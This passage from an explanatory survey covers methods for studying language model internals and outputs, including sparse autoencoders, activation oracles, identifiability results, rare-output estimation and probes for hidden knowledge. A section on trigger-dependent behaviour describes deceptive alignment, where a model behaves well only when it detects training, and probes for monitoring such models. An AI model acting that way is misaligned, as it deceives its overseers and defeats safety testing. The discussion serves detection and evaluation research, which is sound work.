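The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. Training needs activations from a large amount of text but no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and writes a description, such as "city names". For Llama-3.1-8B, one published set of SAEs has 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activations.

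The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a feature's true strength is 3 and λ is 1, the loss (3 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 2.5. Newer versions avoid this, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features.

A bigger problem is that a feature with a convincing description may play no part in the model's computation. Researchers can test this by removing or strengthening the feature and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the description. They can also replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

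Circuit tracing builds circuits out of features. Circuit Tracer, which Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the model's feed-forward steps with a cross-layer transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that imitates what those steps do across several layers. For a single prompt, the method produces a graph that shows which features are active and how strongly each one directly affects others. For the fog sentence, the graph might show a feature for bad weather strengthening one for cancelled flights, which raises the logit of "train".

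The graph describes the substitute network, which only approximates the original model. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. Researchers usually have to prune the graph before they can read it, and they can test whether its main links are real by intervening in the original model.

### Models trained to describe activations

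Patchscopes tries to make activations easier to interpret by having the model itself explain in words what they mean. The researcher writes a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", replaces the vector at the question mark with the activation, and lets the model continue. An ordinary model is never trained on inserted activations, so the answer may be distorted. LatentQA therefore fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations.

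Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used more varied training data for this in *Activation Oracles*. There were about a million examples in total, according to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a blog post about later tests. About 600,000 of them involve identifying words before or after the activation's position, and the rest are questions about system prompts and other texts. The abstract of *Activation Oracles* reports that the resulting models can recover information that fine-tuning put into a model, even when the input text doesn't contain it.

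However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle found anything in the activation beyond the text. The oracle may have reconstructed the nearby words from the activation and inferred the answer from them, or it may have learned the answer in its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) showed that a method without access to the target model's internals can do well on a commonly used benchmark task. The paper also found that the descriptions often reflect the describing model's knowledge of the world rather than the target model's.

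In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested released oracles on tasks where the nearby text couldn't reveal the answer. In one test, the target model received either a complete problem or one missing essential information, such as a question about a swimming pool's floor area that omitted its length and width. The researchers then selected phrases that occurred in the model's reasoning about both versions, such as "No, because it's a", so that the tokens were identical but the activations came from different situations. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases.

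They recommend more tests of this kind and a comparison in which the oracle receives no activations. In their experiments on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. But they also found some real signal, since an oracle could detect a small artificial change to a model's activations before any difference appeared in the model's text.

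Better training has so far had a limited effect. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used activations from more layers and text that the target model had written itself, among other changes. This made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports the opposite error, in which an oracle trained further on specific concepts can confidently fail to name a concept that a linear probe can still find in the oracle's own activations. A negative answer is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

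Models that describe activations also do poorly when the activations come from a different model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations by how well each description predicted where in a text the same pattern would appear. A fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached a correlation of about 0.50, compared with 0.21 for Qwen3-8B and at most 0.34 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

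### Costs and claims compared

The two families differ in what they require and what they can establish, although there is also a lot of variation within each.

| | Black-box methods | White-box methods |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Text or output probabilities | Activations, and for some methods weights and gradients |
| Labelled data | Usually none for attribution; matched sentences for tests of grammar | Labels for probes, paired prompts for patching, unlabelled text for SAEs and the tuned lens |
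| Compute | From two runs for one comparison to thousands for a long document | One run for the logit lens, many for patching, extensive training for SAEs and activation oracles |
| Researcher time | Mostly spent on choosing inputs and controls | Low for a lens; high for a circuit, whose parts need interpretation |
| Transfer between architectures | The same procedure works on any model with suitable outputs | Probes, SAEs and circuits usually need fitting again for each model |
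| Causal claim | Changing this input changes the output | None from a probe or lens alone; with patching, changing this part changes the output |

White-box methods differ widely in how much work they take. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation to running a model, so for monitoring millions of answers it may need less computation than repeated sampling. Finding a circuit can take weeks of work, and the result may still describe only one narrow task.

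### When to look inside

In their survey, Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis, which uses interventions to study internal computation, is necessary for verifying how a model produces a behaviour. They say it is most needed for finding hidden intentions that don't show in the outputs, confirming that a model lacks a capability, and giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. Behavioural tests can show that a capability exists, but failing to elicit it doesn't show that it is absent. Because mechanistic analysis takes a lot of time and resources, they recommend it as a complement to behavioural tests.

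The argument is strongest for questions about how a model works. For absent capabilities and guarantees, it shows that outputs aren't enough, but it doesn't show that current white-box methods are enough. The survey warns against concluding that a model doesn't encode a property just because a probe failed to find it. It also says that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token rather than behaviour over a long answer.

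There is also a good case for trying simple behavioural methods first. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* argues that there is little reason to prefer an oracle to a model that just reads the text if the answer can be recovered from the nearby text. In their study of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with activation oracles, SAEs or another tool that describes activations in words than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

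This result is narrow. It concerns the effects of inputs, and the researchers excluded patching because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The same kinds of tools have helped in audits of models with deliberately trained quirks. Still, one of these investigations, with 5 to 15 prompt edits, costs about $1–2, so it makes sense to run one before searching for a circuit, if only to establish which behaviour the circuit has to explain.

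## What identical or similar outputs leave undetermined

Two programs can give the same answer to every question and still work differently inside. For example, one might compute XOR as "either but not both" and the other as "first only or second only".

| Inputs | Output of both programs | First program: "either", "both" | Second program: "first only", "second only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | false | false, false | false, false |
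| false, true | true | true, false | false, true |
| true, false | true | true, false | true, false |
| true, true | false | true, true | false, false |

The two programs give the same output in every row, but their intermediate values hold different information. When exactly one input is true, the first program's intermediate values are the same whichever input that is, so a probe couldn't recover which one is true. A probe on the second program could, but it couldn't distinguish two true inputs from two false ones.

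A language model's output distribution contains much more information than a single true or false, and it determines one part of the model's internals.

### What identical output distributions fix

The linear identifiability theorem, which Roeder and colleagues published in 2021, concerns two models whose final hidden vectors, here written h(x) and h′(x) for a text x, have the same number of dimensions. If the models give the same output distribution after every text, and one of them meets a diversity condition, then a single invertible matrix A relates their final vectors:

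h(x) = A · h′(x) for every text x

The matrix also determines how the two models' last layers are related. The diversity condition requires that both a model's final vectors and the differences between the rows of its last layer span the whole space.

The earlier four-token network with final vectors (a, b) meets this condition. Any other two-dimensional network with the same outputs must therefore differ from it only by a change of coordinates, as the network with final vectors (a + b, b) does.

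Now suppose the final vectors had a third entry, which every token's row multiplied by zero. That entry could take any value without affecting the outputs. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to such models, and to pairs of models with different numbers of dimensions, by proving that the linear relation still holds for the parts of the vectors that affect the output.

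Researchers can use this to work out which of their findings would carry over to another model with the same outputs. In some models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Multiplying by an invertible matrix keeps parallel lines parallel, so under suitable conditions either all models with the same output distribution have this property or none do. Marconato and colleagues prove the same for several other linear properties, including whether a linear probe can detect if a text is in English. Angles don't carry over, as the two four-token networks showed.

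The theorem covers only the final vectors and the last layer. The earlier layers can differ in number and design, so two networks could compute XOR in the two ways above and still produce identical final vectors. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

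### Why similar outputs guarantee less

Separately trained models almost never have exactly the same output distributions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have a small KL divergence between their output distributions without having nearly equivalent final vectors.

In their construction, a model's final vectors form one cluster for each token it might predict. A second model has the same clusters in a different order. A version with four tokens fits on a compass. The first network puts "train" in the north, "bus" in the east, "plane" in the south and "taxi" in the west. The second network swaps "train" and "bus". Each token's row points towards its own cluster. If the final vectors have length 1 and the rows have length 3, the networks make these predictions when the text calls for "train":

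| Next token | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| train | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| bus | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| plane | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| taxi | 4.5% | 0.2% |

The KL divergence is 0.13. If the rows have length 10 instead, both networks give "train" a probability of 99.99%, and the divergence falls below 0.0005. The clusters haven't moved, and no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other, because a linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, and "train" is opposite "plane" in the first network but "taxi" in the second.

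Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair of models. Lengthening the rows from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between them from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are perfectly linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

They also found reordered clusters in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, while a retrained copy placed them between cars and horses. The networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is good evidence that networks with similar performance can have different representations, but weaker evidence about networks with nearly identical outputs, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. Their final vectors also had only two dimensions, far fewer than in a language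 model.

KL divergence misses these differences because it gives little weight to unlikely tokens. The paper therefore proposes a log-likelihood variance distance, which looks at each token's log-probability relative to that of a reference token. It rescales these values, measures how much the gap between the two models varies from one input to another, and takes the largest result for any token. It also makes a similar comparison across tokens. If this distance is at most ε and the models meet some technical conditions, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

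2 · M · ε

where M is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.00012 for the bound to say anything. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply even with two dimensions.

A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure, the root mean square distance between the two models' centred logits. In the compass example, this distance rises from 4.2 to 14.1 as the rows get longer, even though the KL divergence falls. The paper proves that if the logit distance is small compared with how much the logits vary, the two models' final vectors are close to linearly related.

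A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither model ever gives a token a probability below some minimum τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ [4 · (log τ)² / τ] · KL

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in brackets is at least 23 million. Even at a KL divergence of 0.001, the bound would allow a squared logit distance of about 23,000, so it is useless in practice.

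Distillation trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher", and the training objective can affect what linear probes can recover from the student's internal vectors. Nielsen and colleagues tested this with bird pictures labelled with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence between their output probabilities and the teacher's identified the species well, but linear probes on their final vectors recovered the attributes only slightly more often than the roughly 3% expected by chance. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, the probes came within 17 percentage points of their accuracy on the teacher.

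The comparison is partly confounded because the logit-trained students also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher on this dataset. These were also image classifiers with ten-dimensional final vectors. Still, researchers who probe an open model as a substitute for a closed one shouldn't assume that their results transfer just because the two models make similar predictions.

### One task, two proposed algorithms

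Researchers have used modular addition to test whether networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm. Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12, and concluded that different networks used different algorithms.

In both algorithms, the network first places the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs and reads off the number at the resulting angle. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the inputs' positions. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The logits for a candidate answer c to the sum a + b are

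Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, or 30 degrees on an ordinary clock. For 7 + 6 and 10 + 3, both algorithms correctly give 1 the highest logit. In the Clock algorithm that logit is 1 for both sums, but in the Pizza algorithm it is 0.97 for 7 + 6 and 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are further apart on the circle. For 9 + 3, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and every logit is 0. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The trained network therefore combined several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

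Someone could tell the algorithms apart by looking at the networks' logits, but not by looking only at their correct answers. After isolating single circles in one network, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Output probabilities can therefore give evidence about an algorithm that text can't, if researchers already have candidate algorithms whose predictions differ.

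Later researchers dispute that there were two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks that Zhong's team had released, studying first-layer neurons in groups instead of one by one. In both the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance within a group, and the points formed nearly identical discs. They conclude that both designs implement the same algorithm and that the Clock version doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a shared abstract algorithm despite the low-level differences.

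The exception was a network that joined the two inputs' vectors end to end instead of adding them. Its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four dimensions instead of two. So whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how abstractly one describes the algorithm. Both sides of the dispute relied on logits, gradients and activations because the networks' answers alone were not enough.

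### Progress and structure that test scores miss

Modular addition is also the standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but fails on new ones for a long time, then improves suddenly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm a small transformer had learned and tracked its development during training. They found that the network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the general mechanism, and finally removed the memorised solutions. Two saved versions of a network could therefore have equally poor test scores even though one had already built much of the mechanism.

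Part of the apparent suddenness comes from measuring accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a score can jump from 0 to 1 when a smoothly changing quantity crosses a threshold. For example, if the correct answer's probability rises from 1% to 45% while a wrong answer's falls from 95% to 50%, accuracy stays at zero, although the output probabilities would show the progress.

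A language model's output probabilities may not reveal everything about it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that researchers introduced internal progress measures because these change more smoothly than accuracy or loss and so give an earlier signal. The paper's own measures don't require an analysis of the specific task, but they reveal less about what the network has learned.

A more general worry is that a network might perform well with badly organised internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that ordinary training tends to split what should be one function into redundant pieces and mix those pieces with unrelated functions. For instance, a language model might handle verb agreement with one mechanism in statements and another in questions. Its sentences would be correct in both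 cases, but fine-tuning that changed agreement in statements might leave questions unaffected.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but respond differently to interventions that change part of the system.

A strong version of the hypothesis is open to doubt. The later work on modular addition found orderly structures across many networks, and in synthetic experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, wider networks learned more similar representations. But networks with similar representations could all have converged on the same fractured solution. One could also object that an untidy representation is adequate if it solves the task. This seems reasonable for a finished model that always receives familiar inputs, but less so for one that developers will edit, retrain or use in new situations.

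### What a clean test record shows

So far we have assumed that the outputs are known, but nobody has tried most inputs. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so if the behaviour never appears in n tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n.

Sampling can show that a behaviour is rare, but not that it is absent. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 tests, its rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 cases a day for a service with a million daily requests. Establishing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion tests with no occurrences. Even then, the bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

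Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs without sampling until they occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight types of text. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

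Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change:

P(event) = average over samples from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, otherwise 0]

Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and researchers make the inputs that cause it 100,000 times as likely. The event then occurs in a tenth of the samples. The researchers count each occurrence as 1/100,000, so their estimate is again one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find suitable inputs.

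Their other approach splits each final hidden vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. A thousand vectors then give a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare token, so the method doesn't need to find an input that causes the event. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

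The authors still see promise in estimating an output's probability without searching for an input that produces it, because that search can be hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

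*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest events and so estimates their probability as zero. Recombining the vectors tends to overestimate the probability because the two parts aren't independent. Wu and Hilton also adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

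Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that breaks a rare event into easier steps. An event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the one before. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method, applied to activations, beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit, the recombination method could do better because of its upward bias.

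### Forecasts from outputs, and estimates from weights

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses output probabilities to predict risks at a larger scale than the tests covered. It calls the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A model may refuse a harmful request in every test, but the log-probability of a harmful answer still shows how likely that answer was.

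The highest elicitation probability rises predictably as the number of queries grows. Suppose the highest among 100 queries is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, and the highest among 1,000 is e⁻¹⁰, or about 45 in a million. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be e⁻⁵ (0.7%) among 10,000 queries and e⁻²·⁵ (8%) among 100,000. The actual method fits the trend to the ten highest values in the test set.

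The researchers tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, with requests for information about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

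These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Most of the experiments also needed the model's log-probability for an answer the researchers supplied, and commercial interfaces often don't return that number. Researchers can sample repeatedly instead, but that takes far more model runs.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that works with text alone. The method uses a second model's token vectors to turn random numbers into prompts, then moves in steps towards prompts that produce more extreme responses. With as few as 200 model runs, the researchers estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. These estimates apply only to the artificial prompts, so they can help compare models but don't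 show how often users will see the behaviour. They also changed substantially when a different second model supplied the token vectors.

Other methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling leads to a rare answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) matched most brute-force estimates of how often harmful answers occur, using 1,000 samples instead of 10,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain that this method changes the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, and needs examples of such answers. They instead make the rare answer more common by changing the weights, which requires no examples. They then correct the estimate using the ratio between the original and altered models' probabilities for each answer.

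| Study | Access used | What varies | Scale of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Gradients or activations | Inputs | Probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Parulekar and Liu | Activations | Inputs | Probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Jones and colleagues | Mostly output probabilities | Queries and sampled answers | Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries |
| Eshra and colleagues | Text | Artificial prompts | 12 models, as few as 200 runs |
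| Yang and colleagues | Weights | Sampled answers | Probabilities down to 10⁻⁹ |

Access to internals clearly helps estimate the probabilities of the rarest events. Yang and colleagues report that, for the appearance of particular tokens with a probability below one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. But they tested only small models, GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the 95th-percentile error for such events on GPT-2 was still 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

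### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

Some behaviours are rare because they depend on a specific condition, such as a phrase, a date or a sign that the model is no longer under test. If the trigger were one sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random five-token prompt would match it about three times in 10²⁴. A forecast based on ordinary queries wouldn't help either, because their probabilities of eliciting the behaviour show no trend leading to the trigger.

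Wu and Hilton describe deceptive alignment as a particularly difficult case, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only in training. They suggest constructing a distribution broad enough to give every possible real-world input at least a tiny probability, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be very strict, or the model might meet it by accident. Current methods are far from able to make this estimate for a large model.

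A probe might detect a triggered behaviour even if nobody knows the trigger, provided the model's activations change in a recognisable way before it acts. Probes are therefore more promising for monitoring a model in use than for establishing beforehand that it is safe, because the mechanism may be inactive on ordinary inputs and give the probe nothing to detect. Researchers also need examples to train the probe, which they can get from model organisms, models deliberately trained to respond to a trigger. A probe that works on these models may still fail on a behaviour that arose without deliberate training, which might change the activations differently or in no way that a linear probe can detect.

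### If the outputs agree on every input

If two models give the same output distribution after every possible text, differences in their internals are irrelevant to predicting what the unmodified models will write, because any difference in behaviour would have to appear in the outputs.

Nobody can verify that two large models agree on every input, because even GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Researchers can test only a sample, so they need some reason to think that the agreement extends beyond it. Knowing that the two models use the same mechanism could provide that reason, although the evidence for a mechanism also comes from a limited set of inputs.

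Models with identical outputs can also respond differently to the same kind of change when developers fine-tune them, remove knowledge, or strengthen or suppress features. In the XOR example, suppose a fault fixes one intermediate value at "false". If that value is "both" in the first program, the program wrongly returns "true" when both inputs are true. If it is "first only" in the second program, the program wrongly returns "false" when only the first input is true. Someone who had seen only the original outputs could not have predicted which error would occur.

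## Knowledge that shows in activations but not in output probabilities

A model can hold information that its outputs don't reflect. Researchers have measured this most directly for facts. When a model answers a question wrongly, a probe on its activations can sometimes pick out the right answer. Nobody trained the models in these studies to withhold information, so any gap between what a probe finds and what the model outputs is a by-product of ordinary training.

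### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Because a single answer can depend on wording and luck, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, examine how a score ranks many possible answers. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and define knowledge of a fact as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and there are two correct and three incorrect candidate answers. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The scores are invented.

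| Answer | Correct | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Canberra | yes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The city of Canberra | yes | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Perth | no | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **K** | | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |

The answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. By this measure, "Canberra" scores higher than "Melbourne" and "Perth" but lower than "Sydney", while "The city of Canberra" scores higher than only "Perth", so K is 3/6. Every extra token lowers the product, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The length-normalised score corrects for this by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. For the four tokens of "The city of Canberra", this turns 0.02 into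 0.38.

To measure P(True), researchers give the model the question with a proposed answer and ask whether that answer is correct. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "correct" rather than "incorrect".

These three scores are external because they use only output probabilities. The internal score comes from a linear probe, which uses the activations after the question and answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every possible external score.

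### Right answers that the models never wrote

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. These questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, each model generated its most likely answer and then 1,000 random samples, and another language model marked them as correct or incorrect. The dataset's own answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, and in those cases the researchers added it to the set of answers.

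The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and every type of question. P(True) was always the best external score, and the average relative gap between it and the probe was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In Llama, P(True) came much closer to the probe than the other two external scores did, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which external scores the researchers try.

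On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every incorrect candidate, although the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure drops to 7.2% if the model must also have given the answer a probability below 1%.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. Only the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above the incorrect ones.

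However, the probe's scores were 0.465 for "Volvo Buses", 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group". It rated every candidate as more likely wrong than right, and its perfect K depended on the 0.015 difference between "Volvo" and "BMW Group". A correct ranking is therefore weaker evidence than the phrase "the model knows" suggests. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a middling probe score can mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't separate true statements from false ones.

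The practical gain was also modest. The models' most likely answers were correct 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the sample with the highest answer probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. Adding the missing right answers to the samples raised the probe's result to 32.0%, but a real user wouldn't have those answers.

### Does the probe have an unfair advantage?

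The probe learned from about 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, while the external scores involved no training. Like any probe, it may have learned part of the task itself, such as how specific an answer should be.

Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the probe's training data, along with training questions that might reveal a test answer, for example by naming the spouse a test question asks about. They used incorrect answers from the models themselves, because a probe trained on implausible made-up answers might learn to detect what is unlikely rather than what is false. They also trained only on questions the model had answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to distinguish between answers to the same question.

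Measuring K within each question controls for question difficulty. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that probes using activations recorded before a model wrote anything could predict whether it would answer correctly. A probe that only detects easy questions could do well on that test, but it would have a K of zero because it would give every answer to a question the same score.

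These controls don't remove the difference in training. The paper doesn't compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text of the questions and answers, or with one trained on output probabilities. The second comparison would be especially informative. Since the last layer is linear, a linear classifier trained on the full logits could in principle use anything that a linear probe finds in the final hidden vector, and it would count as an external score. The probe may find more in earlier layers, but the study shows only that one trained probe beats three untrained scores, not that it beats every possible external score, which the definition requires.

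Each question also had only one wording, although the definition averages K over all paraphrases. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order and translated them. Probes and P(True) both became worse at telling true from false, even though the researchers trained new probes on the altered statements. For Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements, P(True) worsened faster than the probes. Other wordings could therefore change K for both kinds of score, and might even widen the gap between them.

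### How much is already in the logits?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is visible in the output probabilities. They gave models logical premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 problems, half of which had an invalid conclusion, so its accuracy was 50%.

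The team compared three levels of access using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. AUROC resembles K, but it usually compares answers across different questions.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
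| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model gave "YES" a higher logit than "NO" every time, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "YES" raised its accuracy to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt. The probe added only 0.076 to the AUROC in this model and 0.008 in the largest.

This result doesn't directly overturn the earlier finding about facts. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that is equally overconfident about every answer can still have a perfect K. Villuri and colleagues also didn't repeat the ranking test. Their problems supply all the information needed, whereas the earlier questions require the model to recall a fact.

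Another result in their study casts more doubt on the 40% figure. When they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, one ordering of the options made Qwen3-4B rank the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.03. Gekhman and colleagues read P(True) from the letters "A" and "B" in a single prompt. P(True) was their best external score, so it can't have failed this badly, but another prompt might have narrowed the gap.

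Probes can also succeed by picking up visible features of an answer. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, a classifier using ten features of the text, such as length and completeness, reached an AUROC of at least 0.947 for the 4B model, while probes reached at most 0.837. The wrong answers were often fragments, so judging them didn't require access to activations.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such cues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training a probe to detect whether that word was the right verdict. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word could help the probe on its own. But if correct answers tend to be shorter, a non-linear probe could still combine the two,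 learning that "True" is usually right after a short answer and "False" after a long one.

Other results suggest that activations contain information that output probabilities don't. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes with the models' own confidence on the half of the items where confidence was highest. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong. The probes' AUROC was higher than that of the models' confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30, depending on the type of probe.

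*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined responses that had not stated an answer in their first 48 tokens. In predicting whether the eventual answer would be correct, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier given the same text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were incorrect, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Bringing out the answer with a different prompt

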